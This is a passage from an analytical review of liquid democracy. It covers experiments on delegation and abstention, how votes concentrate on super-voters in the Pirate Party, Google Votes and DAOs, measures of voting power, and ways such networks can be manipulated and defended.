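All of these results assume that voters make mistakes independently, which Berinsky and colleagues admit is unrealistic. This assumption makes direct voting look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, misleading evidence on one question in five limits even a huge electorate to 80% accuracy. Delegating every vote to a person who is right 80% of the time then loses no accuracy, whereas in the star it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

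Shared mistakes also make it harder to say who is a good delegate. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study groups that receive public news, such as an audit or a false report, after people delegate but before anyone votes. Suppose the news is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Ordinary voters are right 60% of the time either way. One expert is always right when the news is accurate but right only 40% of the time when it is misleading, which averages to 70%. If everyone delegates to the expert, the group is also right 70% of the time, while a large group voting directly is almost certain to be right.

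In another of their examples, half of the voters are right 60% of the time, whether the news is accurate or misleading. The other half are always right after accurate news and right 30% of the time after misleading news, or 65% on average. If everyone votes directly, a large group fails whenever the news is misleading. If each voter in the second half delegates to a different voter in the first half, the group is almost always right, even though every delegation goes to someone who is right less often on average.

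Gilbert and colleagues' safest remedy is to delegate only to people who are better in both situations. There may be few such people, and voters would have to know how others will react to news that hasn't arrived yet. Gilbert and colleagues assume that some outside source supplies this information and leave open how anyone could obtain it.

The models also leave out strategy. Their voters delegate to get the right answer, and their delegates vote for what they believe. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) instead treats delegation as a game in which voting directly takes effort. One vote among millions hardly ever decides anything, so a voter who mainly wants to save effort has little reason to look for the most competent delegate. A delegate may want votes in order to trade them or to win office.

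Finally, a delegate can be more competent than a voter only on questions that have a correct answer. Many national questions combine a matter of fact with a matter of value. A decision to raise the minimum wage depends on whether the rise would reduce employment, which is a factual question even though economists may disagree about the answer, and on whether a given rise in pay is worth a given loss of jobs, which is a value judgment. A voter who delegates to an economist for help with the first question also hands over the second, on which the economist is no more competent than anyone else.

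## What experiments with real voters found

Two research teams have tested whether delegation helps real groups find the right answer, and they drew nearly opposite conclusions. The largest group had 125 members, and every question had an answer that the researchers could check, so neither team tested anything close to a national decision.

### Colleagues answering quiz questions

Alongside their theorems, Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments in 2022 with 168 people. Delegation depends on people knowing something about each other, so the researchers used existing groups of 14 to 50 people: staff at company workshops, a university class, a research department and people attending academic conferences. Revel, whose thesis covers the same experiments, adds that not everyone in a group knew everyone else.

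The 15 topics included recognising landmarks, naming the film a piece of music came from, and predicting football results. Each topic had eight yes-or-no questions. Five groups faced four topics each and the last group faced twelve. Participants read a description of each topic and, before seeing the questions, chose either to answer all eight themselves or to name a colleague to answer for them. At the end they also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting using the same people and questions. The researchers offered no reward for correct answers.

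Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 choices, or 46% of the time. The rate ranged from 22% for recognising flags to 80% for predicting the results of American basketball games.

Less competent people delegated more often, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.17. According to the researchers' fitted curve, someone who is right half the time has about a 57% chance of delegating, and someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance. These figures come from the published formula with one sign corrected, because the formula as printed would give a typical delegation rate of about 5%.

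People also had some ability to pick good delegates. The thesis sorts participants into four bands by their competence on each topic:

| Average competence in the band | Share of participants | Share of delegations received |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 32% | 21% |
| 75% | 35% | 32% |
| 88% | 17% | 31% |

The most competent band received nearly twice its share of the delegations, but the least competent band also received its full share. The rank correlation between people's competence and their chance of being chosen was 0.17, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. The table implies that a chosen delegate was right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a participant picked at random.

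Many people delegated to someone less competent than themselves. When members of the best band delegated, 64% of their delegations went to a lower band. This contradicts the assumption in Kahng and colleagues' model that voters delegate only to people who know more than they do, but it fits the looser model in which more competent people are more likely to be chosen.

Votes mostly stayed spread out. Only about 5% of the people who voted directly had received five or more delegations. The exception was a group of 36 people at a conference, where one person collected more than half of the votes on predicting Wimbledon tennis results, so that person's answers decided all eight questions.

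The published article puts the accuracy comparison in an online appendix, but Revel reports it in the thesis. Delegation raised the average competence behind each vote by about 3 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Groups also answered correctly about 3 points more often than under direct voting, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.23). With a standard error of 2.5 points, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8.

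Berinsky and colleagues nevertheless write that their results consistently show liquid democracy enhancing collective intelligence. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that delegation moved votes towards somewhat more competent people. They prove that this is enough to protect a very large group, provided that nobody's share of the votes stays large. The experiments' groups of 14 to 50 people were too small to show whether that would hold in a country.

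The researchers also fixed delegations that would have failed in a real vote. Four pairs of people delegated to each other, and some participants named a colleague who never completed the survey. In these cases the researchers counted the delegators' own answers, which was possible only because everyone who completed the survey had answered every question.

### A known expert and a prize in a box

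*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants did not have to find an expert themselves. In the first, 300 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, took part over video calls in groups of 5 or 15. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, and the group had to choose the right one by majority vote. Each participant received a private message naming a colour, along with the probability that the message was correct.

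One person in five was an expert, whose message was right 70% of the time. Everybody knew who the experts were. Each non-expert's message had a 50% to 70% chance of being right, and each knew only their own chance. Experts always had to vote. In some rounds non-experts could delegate their vote to an expert, whom the computer chose at random, and in others they could abstain.

It often isn't obvious that someone who is right 55% of the time should delegate to someone who is right 70% of the time, because a single vote matters only when the others are closely divided.

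Take Dan, a non-expert in a group of five. If all the others vote for themselves, delegating can change the result only when Dan disagrees with the expert and two of the other three agree with Dan. Dan is then choosing between the expert plus one ordinary voter, and himself plus two ordinary voters. Let *p* be the expert's competence, *q* Dan's and *r* that of each ordinary voter. Delegating is the better choice if

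$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

With *p* at 70% and *r* at 60%, Dan should delegate if he is right less than about 61% of the time. If one of the others has already delegated, the expert has two votes, and Dan's delegation matters only if both remaining voters agree with him. The last term in the formula is then squared, and Dan should delegate only if he is right less than about 51% of the time.

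Dan doesn't know how many others will delegate, so the best rule lies in between. Mooers and colleagues calculate that non-experts in a group of five should delegate only if they are right less than 54% of the time. They also prove that, under their assumptions, some such rule always beats universal voting, in which everyone has to cast their own vote. Abstention carries no such guarantee. The possible gains in the experiment were small, however:

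| Chance that the group is right | 5 people, 1 expert | 15 people, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal voting | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the experts vote | 70.0% | 78.4% |

Delegation gives the best result when about 22% of non-experts delegate in the small group and 16% in the larger one. With abstention, about 40% should abstain in both groups.

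Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, and the result was the same in the last ten rounds alone. Abstention rates were close to the ideal.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. None of the differences between the rules was statistically significant, partly because delegation and universal voting led to the same decision more than 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used resampling to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing at random from the original participants and forming new groups using the choices they had actually made. In each repetition, they counted which of two rules was right more often, using only the decisions on which the two disagreed.

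Universal voting beat delegation in 70% of the repetitions for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15, but it beat abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

Universal voting was right more often than delegation in about two thirds of the repetitions. The paper's introduction misstates this, saying that universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time when the two methods disagreed. In the most typical repetition for groups of five, universal voting was right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. Since the two disagreed on only about a quarter of decisions, the overall gap was about 2 percentage points.

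Resampling also can't make up for a shortage of data. If two rules were equally accurate, one or the other would still lead in at least 70% of repetitions in about six experiments out of ten. The 70% figure also averages two different results. In half of the sessions, people who delegated never said how they would have voted, so the researchers simulated their votes. Universal voting led in 85% of the repetitions based on those sessions. In the other half, the researchers recorded everyone's vote, and universal voting led in 55% of repetitions, close to a tie. The laboratory results therefore establish that people delegate too much, but are only weak evidence that this makes groups' decisions less accurate.

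### Moving dots

Telling people that they are right 55% of the time and an expert 70% of the time may push them to delegate. Real voters have only a vague sense of how well informed they are. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online with 550 people, using a task from vision research. Participants saw 300 moving dots for one second. A few dots moved together to the left or the right, and the rest moved at random. Participants had to say which way the few were moving, and then chose whether to vote. Half could delegate instead, and the other half could abstain.

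The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best scores over the previous 40 tasks. Everyone recorded their own answer before deciding whether to vote, so this time the researchers didn't have to simulate anything.

Delegation was again much more common than abstention, more than twice as common in groups of five. It also did worse than in the first experiment. Universal voting was right most often at every group size, with abstention close behind and delegation last. Groups of five were right about 65% of the time, and groups of 125 were right 90% to 95% of the time. The table shows how often universal voting was ahead when the researchers resampled the data.

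| Group size | Ahead of delegation | Ahead of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% of repetitions | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

This is stronger evidence against delegation than the first experiment produced, at least for groups of 15, which made 720 decisions under each rule. The figures for groups of 125 come from only one group under each rule. The loss from delegation was still modest. In groups of five, universal voting was again right in 54% of the disagreements in the typical repetition.

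The experts were only slightly more accurate than everyone else, which explains much of the result. In the groups of 5 and 15, experts were right 63% of the time and everyone else 58%. In the group of 125, where the task was harder, the figures were 59% and 55.5%. Participants judged their own accuracy well on average, but thought the experts were right about 70% of the time. Over 40 tasks, luck alone typically moves a person's score by about 8 percentage points, so some of the "experts" had only been lucky.

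The jury theorem shows what such a small advantage is worth. If people make mistakes independently, their average accuracy implies the following:

| Group size | Everyone votes | Only the experts vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 63% |
| 15 | 76% | 69% |
| 125 | 91% | 82% |

The experts would have needed a much bigger lead to make up for the lost votes. This experiment should have favored delegation more than the first, because around a tenth of the participants were wrong more often than right over all 120 tasks, whereas in the first experiment nobody's message was worse than a coin toss. A group gains when people who are usually wrong hand over their votes, but the less accurate participants were hardly more likely to do so.

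### Why people delegate more than they abstain

People use abstention and delegation to an expert very differently, even though both remove a poorly informed vote. Mooers and colleagues suspect that people who can delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others are doing the same, while people thinking of abstaining are more likely to wonder who will vote instead.

The behaviour of well-informed participants in the first experiment fits this explanation. Non-experts whose message was right at least 65% of the time were nearly as reliable as the experts, so their votes were worth keeping. In groups of five, they chose to delegate 37% of the time but to abstain only 9% of the time. In groups of 15, they delegated 27% of the time and abstained 13% of the time.

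Other explanations fit less well. People might feel that abstaining is cowardly, but that would lead to too little abstention, not too much delegation. They might also distrust the other non-experts and want to give the experts more power, but telling participants after each round how many others had delegated had almost no effect on what they did next.

Mooers and colleagues also calculate that setting the threshold wrongly does more damage under delegation than under abstention, although the damage is small in both cases. In a group of five with one expert, two delegations give the expert three votes and therefore complete control. If two people abstain instead, the remaining three have equal votes, so the other two can outvote the expert. However, in a similar experiment in 2011, Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran found that participants abstained too much.

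These results make abstention a serious alternative to delegation when voters all want the same outcome and differ only in knowledge. National politics rarely meets that condition. People stay away from elections because they are busy, ill or alienated, and those who vote may want different things from those who don't. Methods such as dynamically distributed democracy are meant to correct for that difference, which abstention can't do.

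Delegation doesn't always correct for it either. For local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau, simulations in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) showed that giving absent people's votes to personal delegates made the outcome slightly less accurate than leaving those votes out. Mooers and colleagues looked at conflicting interests only in a simplified example with three voters, where delegation and abstention performed equally well. Delegation helps people who share the expert's aims, while abstention leaves more influence with people who don't.

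### How far the two studies really disagree

The papers disagree more in their wording than in their numbers. Berinsky and colleagues found a gain of about 3 points that could easily be zero, and the first experiment of Mooers and colleagues found a loss of 1 or 2 points that could also be zero. Only the experiment with moving dots produced a reasonably clear result, and the experiments' designs give good reasons to expect a clear result from that one.

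In the quiz, participants chose their own delegates from dozens of colleagues. They often chose badly, but they didn't all choose the same person, so many independent judgements remained. In the other experiments, every delegated vote went to a small group the researchers had labelled as experts. This guaranteed that votes went, on average, to better-informed people, but it also concentrated them. A national trust network would have both problems, since citizens would have to find the experts themselves and might well choose the same few famous people.

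The gap in knowledge was also much wider in the quiz. Someone who knows nothing about basketball can gain a lot from a colleague who follows it, while the experts in the moving-dots task were barely better than anyone else. Mooers and colleagues consider a group of five with a stronger expert, who is right 90% of the time, and four other members who are right between 50% and 70% of the time. They calculate that universal voting would succeed about 79% of the time, and that good use of either delegation or abstention would raise this to about 90%.

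The two teams also asked different questions. Berinsky and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people delegate in the way their theorems require, and measured success by whether votes moved towards competent people without concentrating on a few of them. They compared the outcome only with direct voting. Mooers and colleagues paid participants for correct group decisions and set a higher standard, comparing delegation with abstention and with the best that perfectly rational voters could achieve. A group can fall short of that standard even when delegation does it no harm.

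### Seeing what others think

Participants in these experiments couldn't discuss the questions or see each other's answers before voting. Citizens in a trust network would do both, and older experiments on estimation suggest that the network's shape matters when people do.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students in Zurich to answer the same factual questions several times. When students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that the group is right.

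Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. In networks where nobody was more central than anyone else, group estimates became more accurate as people revised them, because those who started closest to the truth changed their answers least. In centralised networks, the outcome depended heavily on the most central people, and group estimates were more likely to get worse. A delegation network with a few very popular delegates resembles a centralised network, and those delegates also hold extra votes.

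People can also improve a network by changing whom they listen to. In *Adaptive Social Networks Promote the Wisdom of Crowds*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) let participants choose whom to follow and gave them feedback on how well people had done. The groups learned to follow accurate members, and their combined estimates could be more accurate than the best individual's. This supports letting citizens withdraw a trust link at any time. But the groups improved because participants soon learned who had been right, which is rarely possible with national policies.

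All three studies dealt with numerical estimates, and no participant delegated a vote. The studies show how influence spreads through a network, which is only part of what happens when people delegate.

### Questions without a right answer

The survey on how to run an MIT research institute was the closest any of this research came to politics. Its questions included whether to offer an undergraduate degree and what the student union should focus on. There were no right answers, so Revel couldn't measure accuracy, but the survey showed what happens when nobody repairs the delegations.

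Loops were rare, and two people delegated to each other in only three cases. The bigger problem was that participants chose delegates from a list of the institute's 263 members, fewer than half of whom took part. Eighty delegations went to 39 people who never filled in the survey, so those votes would have been lost. Software could reduce these losses by letting people name a second choice, as in the ranked delegations that Brill and colleagues study, or by passing votes on, as dynamically distributed democracy does.

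## How votes pile up on a few delegates

In one of the quiz experiments, held at a conference, one person collected more than half of the group's votes on tennis and so decided every answer on that topic. The same has happened on a larger scale in online organisations that let members delegate their votes. Researchers call people who hold these large blocks of votes super-voters.

### Why popular delegates gain more followers

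Chains of delegation would concentrate votes even if nobody could see who was popular. In the upward model of Berinsky and colleagues, newcomers choose a delegate at random and are still more likely to join a large group than a small one.

Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, use a similar model that also allows for fame. The chance that a newcomer who delegates will pick a particular earlier member is proportional to

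$$(\text{direct followers}+1)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ sets how strongly popularity attracts newcomers. At γ = 0, popularity has no effect. At γ = 1, someone with nine direct followers is ten times as likely to be chosen as someone with none, and at γ = 2 a hundred times as likely.

Even at γ = 0, votes pile up on the earliest members. In an organisation of 5,000 where half of the members delegate, the first member can expect to hold about 80 votes, while the average person who votes holds two. Raising γ to 1 barely changes these totals, because a newcomer who prefers popular people will often pick a well-known delegate instead of one of that delegate's followers, and the vote ends up with the same person either way. But at γ = 2, nearly all delegated votes go to one person.

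People seem to follow popularity when they can see it. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in an online community where comments that already had a positive vote were more likely to receive another. A platform's design can strengthen this tendency. Google's internal voting system let employees advertise for delegations, and *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) notes that people who delegated could see who else had done so, which reinforced the delegate's popularity. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall advises organisations not to sort their lists by how many votes each delegate holds, because doing so encourages votes to clump.

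Some delegates also set out to collect votes. In *LiquidFeedback*, Lange (2012) compared the Pirate Party's software to an online role-playing game in which players try to make their character as powerful as possible, in this case by collecting delegations.

### What three real systems recorded

The most detailed record comes from the German Pirate Party. Kling and colleagues studied daily copies of the party's LiquidFeedback database. Hardt and Lopes describe three years of delegated voting at Google. Hall and Sho Miyazaki collected data on about 1,700 proposals in 18 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These organisations run largely on blockchain software and let holders of their digital tokens vote.

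| System | Period | People | Use of delegation | Largest delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Party | August 2010 to November 2013 | 13,836 registered users | 14,964 delegations over the period | 38 people with more than 100 delegations each |
| Google Votes | March 2012 to February 2015 | 15,000 voters | 3.6% of votes; 355 delegations at the end | One reported case with 14 followers |
| 18 DAOs | January 2021 to December 2023 | Over 250,000 voters | 17% of voting power | A small share of all tokens, but a larger share of the votes cast |

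The Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to survey its members' opinions, for example while preparing proposals for a party congress. Most voters received no delegations, and delegations became more unequally distributed over time. The network shifted from friends delegating to each other towards many ordinary members delegating to a few super-voters, who did not delegate back.

Members don't seem to have chosen delegates mainly for their opinions. Before a delegation began, the member and their future delegate had agreed on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two random voters. Delegates were more active than the people who delegated, though, with a median of 64 votes against 42.

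The best-known super-voter was a professor who held no office in the party. Gölz and colleagues quote a *Der Spiegel* report that his "vote was like a decree". After the 2011 party congress, members argued over whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many users became inactive.

The trial at Google had no such trouble, but there was also very little delegation. Most of the votes were about food. At a snack fair in September 2013, nearly 4,600 employees cast over 62,000 votes, of which 4.7% were delegated. That is about 2,900 of the roughly 3,100 votes delegated over the full three years, so almost all the evidence on delegation at Google comes from one event. The delegate with 14 followers was a vegan who had advertised his expertise on a mailing list for vegans. Hardt and Lopes don't give the full distribution of votes, so it is unclear how concentrated they were.

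Unlike both, DAOs usually give members one vote per token, so power is unequal before anyone delegates. Many introduced delegation because few token holders voted. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), the aim was to reduce fatigue by letting holders assign their votes to more active participants. Hall found that delegates voted on only 33% of proposals on average, although the more active ones attracted more tokens.

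Low turnout also explains how someone with a small share of the tokens can have a large share of the votes. MKR is the voting token of an organisation called MakerDAO. *Is there wisdom among the DAO Crowd* found that before October 2021, an average of 4.5% of MKR tokens took part in a vote, and the top voter cast an average of 48% of the votes. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a holder with about 2% of all tokens could cast nearly half of the votes.

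*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* cites a 2023 study of 21 DAOs by Feichtinger and colleagues. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or fewer than ten delegates held over half of the voting rights. Hall is more reassuring about the largest delegates because he compares their holdings with all tokens in circulation, but the share of votes cast is more relevant to the outcome of a particular vote. Hall also advises the research team of a16z crypto, an investor in this industry.

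### Whether super-voters overruled the rest

Only the Pirate Party's record provides direct evidence on this question. Kling and colleagues recounted the votes without delegations and found that 84.9% of results stayed the same. When a single delegate held enough votes to decide the result, that delegate changed it only about a third of the time. A delegate voting by coin toss would have changed it about half the time, so super-voters showed only moderate restraint.

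Super-voters were also more likely than ordinary members to vote with the majority of those who voted in person. Kling and colleagues suggest that social pressure played a part, since votes were public and a super-voter could defeat a proposal alone by voting "no". Members could also withdraw their delegations immediately. But the researchers warn that super-voters who have so far held back from using their power may not always show such restraint.

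The delegations mattered more than this restraint suggests. Proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority. New members approved about 80% of the proposals they voted on, but their approval rate fell below 50% as they gained experience. When the researchers included votes that delegates cast for members, approval settled at about 70%. Kling and colleagues call this a stabilising effect that prevented stagnation. A member who opposed the proposals could equally say that super-voters were pushing them through against the judgement of the most experienced voters.

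The recount can't settle which description is fairer, because it shows what would have happened if the people who delegated had stayed silent, not if they had voted themselves. It also covers only the final votes. In LiquidFeedback, as Grossi and Nitsche explain, delegations also add weight to a person's support for a proposal during the discussion, which helps determine what members vote on. A super-voter could therefore shape the agenda without overturning any result.

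### From counting votes to measuring power

Delegates with different numbers of votes can have equal power, so counting votes, the simplest measure of power, can be misleading. Suppose three delegates hold 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a motion needs more than half of the ten. The first delegate can win with either of the others, but the other two can't win without the first. The delegate with one vote therefore has as much power as the delegate with four.

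The Banzhaf index measures this by counting the winning combinations that would lose if a given delegate left. In the example, the counts are 3, 1 and 1. A similar measure, the Shapley index, is based on the order in which delegates might join a winning side.

When Kling and colleagues compared these indices with the Pirate Party's votes, both underestimated how often delegates with many votes could decide a result. The indices treat every level of approval as equally likely, but the average member approved 71% of proposals, close to the two-thirds threshold where a block of votes matters most. An index that used the observed pattern of approval had about 30% less squared error than the Shapley index, the better of the original two.

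All of these measures take the delegations in force on the day of a vote as given. The expected voting weight proposed by Grossi and colleagues allows for the fact that followers sometimes vote for themselves. Let *p* be the probability that a person leaves a decision to their delegate. A follower's vote reaches the delegate only if the follower and everyone between them stay away. If follower *i* is *dᵢ* steps from the delegate, the number of votes that the delegate can expect to cast is

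$$\text{expected voting weight}=1+\sum_i p^{d_i}$$

Two direct followers give 1 + 2*p* and a chain of two gives 1 + *p* + *p*². These match the PageRank scores for the same arrangements, with *p* in place of α. In a star of *n* people, everyone except the delegate is a direct follower, which gives 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*.

The delegate at the center of a star therefore gains votes with every new follower, while the delegate at the end of a single chain never gets more than 1/(1 − *p*) votes, however long the chain is. The table compares the two.

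| Followers | Chain, *p* = 0.5 | Star, *p* = 0.5 | Chain, *p* = 0.9 | Star, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.71 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 5,001 | 10.00 | 9,001 |

A simple count would give the delegate 10,001 votes in both arrangements in the last row. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that passing votes along chains limits power and that lasting concentration is more likely to come from direct followers. Pirate Party members increasingly delegated straight to super-voters, which fits this view.

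How reassuring this is depends on *p*. In Grossi and Nitsche's main example, half of the members vote in person, which would be a very high turnout for an organisation that votes all the time. Pirate Party members who delegated at least once voted on a median of 42 of the 3,565 issues in the whole period, or about 1%, although many of them were not members throughout. At that rate, a single long chain could deliver about 85 votes instead of two.

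Real delegations also branch. Suppose a delegate has two followers, each of them has two more, and so on for five steps. A simple count gives the delegate 63 votes. The expected weight is only 6 if *p* is 0.5, but about 41 if *p* is 0.9. In the second case, the number of followers doubles at each step while the chance of receiving each vote falls by only a tenth. Chains therefore limit a delegate's power much less when turnout is low and people attract several followers each.

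The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to vote and decides independently. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that turnout varies between people and rises when the stakes are high. A delegate's weight would then shrink on the most important votes and be largest on routine ones that few people watch.

Nitsche helped to develop LiquidFeedback and is an author of both papers on this measure, which follows the software's rules closely. The conclusion also supports a feature that critics blame for super-voters. These connections are a reason to check the choice of *p* and the shape of the examples, though they don't affect the mathematics.

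### Damping, caps and splitting

Boldi and colleagues apply the damping factor α in viscous democracy because online contacts are often weak ties, and because someone who fully trusts a delegate may not trust that delegate's delegate. Only direct votes count for much when α is close to 0, and the system becomes ordinary liquid democracy as α approaches 1. In their example of ten people, the person with the most direct supporters scores highest at α = 0.2, but someone with more indirect support scores highest at α = 0.9.

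The scores follow the same formula as expected voting weight, with α in place of *p*, so damping also does little about concentration that comes from direct followers. At α = 0.5, a delegate with 10,000 direct followers still has 5,001 votes, nearly ten times as many as a delegate with 1,000 direct followers.

Boldi and colleagues simulated an election among computer scientists by having each one vote for a frequent co-author who had published more papers. With α = 0.85, the top scorer in theoretical computer science scored about nine times as high as the runner-up, although the two had published 411 and 402 papers.

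Damping also discards part of each delegated vote. Expected voting weight, by contrast, falls with distance because followers sometimes vote for themselves, and those votes still count in full. With damping at α = 0.5, a person who delegates directly to the casting voter has half the say of one who votes, and a person two steps away has a quarter. Busy citizens would have less influence than those with time to follow every issue, which is the inequality that delegation was supposed to reduce.

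Grossi and Nitsche add that limiting delegation chains or reducing a vote's weight at each step may backfire. People who know their vote will lose weight have a reason to skip the friend they trust and delegate directly to a famous person.

A cap on the number of votes per delegate also limits votes from direct followers. Gölz and colleagues, following LiquidFeedback's developers, object that people can get around a cap by copying a delegate's ballot. Super-voters would keep their influence, but it would become harder to see.

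This objection is only partly convincing. Copying a ballot means turning up for every vote, and many people delegate to avoid that. A cap would therefore still cut off the least active followers, who supply much of a super-voter's weight, but their votes would be lost unless they had named somebody else. A super-voter could also ask allies to collect votes and cast them as instructed, so a cap works best where delegates have no organisation behind them.

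Gölz and colleagues found that splitting each vote among several delegates hardly reduced the largest voting weight compared with giving the whole vote to one of the delegates the voter approved. Splitting can also make it hard for citizens to hold anyone responsible for how their vote was used. If everyone along the way splits their votes in two, a single vote can end up in 1,024 pieces after ten steps.

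### Choosing among several approved delegates

Gölz and colleagues therefore propose that citizens name two or more people they trust and let software pick one. Suppose Ana names Ben and Dan. Ben has delegated to Cara, who holds 40 votes, while Dan has not delegated and holds three. The software sends Ana's vote to Dan because he holds fewer votes than Cara. Each citizen still has a single representative, whose record they can check.

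This rule has a large effect, known in computer science as the power of two choices. If someone throws *n* balls into *n* bins at random, the fullest bin will hold roughly log *n*/log log *n* balls. If each ball instead goes into the emptier of two random bins, the fullest will hold only about log log *n*.

The same happens with delegations when popularity has no effect on whom people name. With a single choice, the largest voting weight grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of members, *t*. With two choices, Gölz and colleagues prove that it is almost certainly close to

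$$\log_2(\ln t)+\text{a constant}$$

The first term is about 3.1 for 5,000 members and 4.3 for 293 million. The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant, but the constant doesn't grow with the population.

Simulations with up to 5,000 members showed a similar advantage when popularity had a moderate effect, up to γ = 1. The largest weight fell even if only some delegators named a second person, and a third name added little. The software had to take existing weights into account when choosing between the two names, because picking one at random did no better than having a single name.

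Finding the best possible assignment is NP-hard, but software can come close by assigning citizens one at a time, always to the delegate with fewer votes. This took little time even for networks as large as the biggest real systems, and Gölz and colleagues think it could work for a whole nation.

Citizens give up the final say over who represents them. The method treats all the people a citizen names as equally good, so it may pass over the one who knows the subject best because that person already has many votes. If the software looks for the best overall assignment, a change in one citizen's list can also move other people's votes. Citizens could rank their delegates instead, but Brill and colleagues found that rules for ranked lists have to compromise between giving citizens the delegates they prefer and keeping delegation chains short.

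The method also fails when everyone names the same few people. At γ = 2 in the simulations, 99% of those who delegated gave the same name twice, nearly always that of the person with the most votes, so the software had nothing to choose between. For some values of γ above 1, asking for two names made the concentration worse, because popular people gained followers twice as fast. Gölz and colleagues consider such values unrealistic, but they had no real delegations to test this on. The only suitable dataset they knew of was the Pirate Party's, which the party's data privacy officer was unable to share.

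## Manipulating the network and defending it

Votes can become concentrated on a few delegates without anyone cheating. People who want power can increase this concentration by inventing supporters, withholding support from rivals, or changing or buying other people's links. Most research on these attacks consists of proofs and simulations, though blockchain organisations provide some real cases.

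### Fake accounts

Suppose five people vote on a motion. Ana, Ben and Cara oppose it and Dan and Eve support it, so it would fail by 3 to 2. Eve then registers two more accounts that never vote and list only her as trusted. Dynamically distributed democracy treats them as absent citizens and passes their votes to Eve. Her ballot now counts as three votes, so the motion passes by 4 to 3.

Eve could also cheat in an ordinary online vote by casting three ballots, but she would have to use the fake accounts in every vote, and their activity might expose them. In a trust network, the accounts can stay idle once their links are set up, so they look like real citizens who did the same.

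Scores computed from links can be easy to inflate. PageRank overcounts loops, so a person can raise their score by exchanging links with a single fake account. Random Walk Decay prevents this, but at α = 0.85 every fake account that links to its owner still adds 0.85 to the owner's score.

Rules that protect minorities also protect groups of fake accounts. MesRank gives every account an equal budget to spend on seats, so in a country of 293 million people with 535 seats, a group of about 550,000 fake accounts that trust only each other could win a seat. MesRank uses only the links between accounts, so it can't distinguish this group from a close-knit community that keeps to itself.

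The obvious defence is to check identities and allow each person one account. A country with a reliable electoral roll could tie accounts to it. This stops invented people from voting, but real people can still sell or lend their accounts. It also shuts out citizens who can't prove who they are, and gives power to whoever keeps the roll.

Another defence is to let anyone open an account but have votes start only from verified people. In the earlier formula for voting weights, this means replacing each person's starting vote with *s*, which is 1 for a verified person and 0 for anyone else:

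$$w_j=s_j+\sum_{i\ \text{absent}}s_iF_{ij}$$

Creating fake accounts no longer gains Eve any votes. The accounts can still receive votes and pass them on, but together they can hold only her own vote and the votes that verified people pass to them through links, so she has to win over real people to gain more.

However, even a weak link can transfer whole votes. In the earlier example of a loop, Ana and Ben were both absent, and Ben's 10% trust in Cara was enough to give her both of their votes. If Cara's account were fake, two real people would lose their votes because of one careless link. A damping factor of 0.85 would reduce Cara's gain from 2 votes to about 0.45, but it would also reduce the weight of every honest delegation.

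The second rule is useful when verifying everyone costs too much, but otherwise it adds nothing to the first. Organisers can verify a few thousand people and use those people's links to decide whom else to trust. Newcomers and isolated communities would have little influence under this rule, since few verified people link to them. This might be acceptable for an online consultation, but it is hard to defend in a national vote, where every citizen is entitled to an equal say.

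### Withholding support from a rival

Verified people can also cheat if they are candidates themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for one seat, which goes to the person with the higher PageRank. Cara and Dan link to Ana, Eve links to Ben, and Ana thinks Ben is the better candidate. The table shows the scores for α = 0.5.

| Whom Ana links to | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2.00 | 2.50 |
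| Nobody | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Cara | 2.67 | 1.50 |

Ana loses to Ben if she honestly links to him, but she can win by naming nobody. She does even better by linking to Cara, one of her supporters, because this creates a loop. Random Walk Decay would remove the gain from the loop and put Ana back at 2.00, but she would still beat Ben by dropping her link to him.

A selection rule is impartial if nobody's own links or votes can affect whether that person is chosen. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, point out that even a simple count of nominations is not impartial. Your nomination doesn't add to your own total, but it can change your rank by adding to a rival's.

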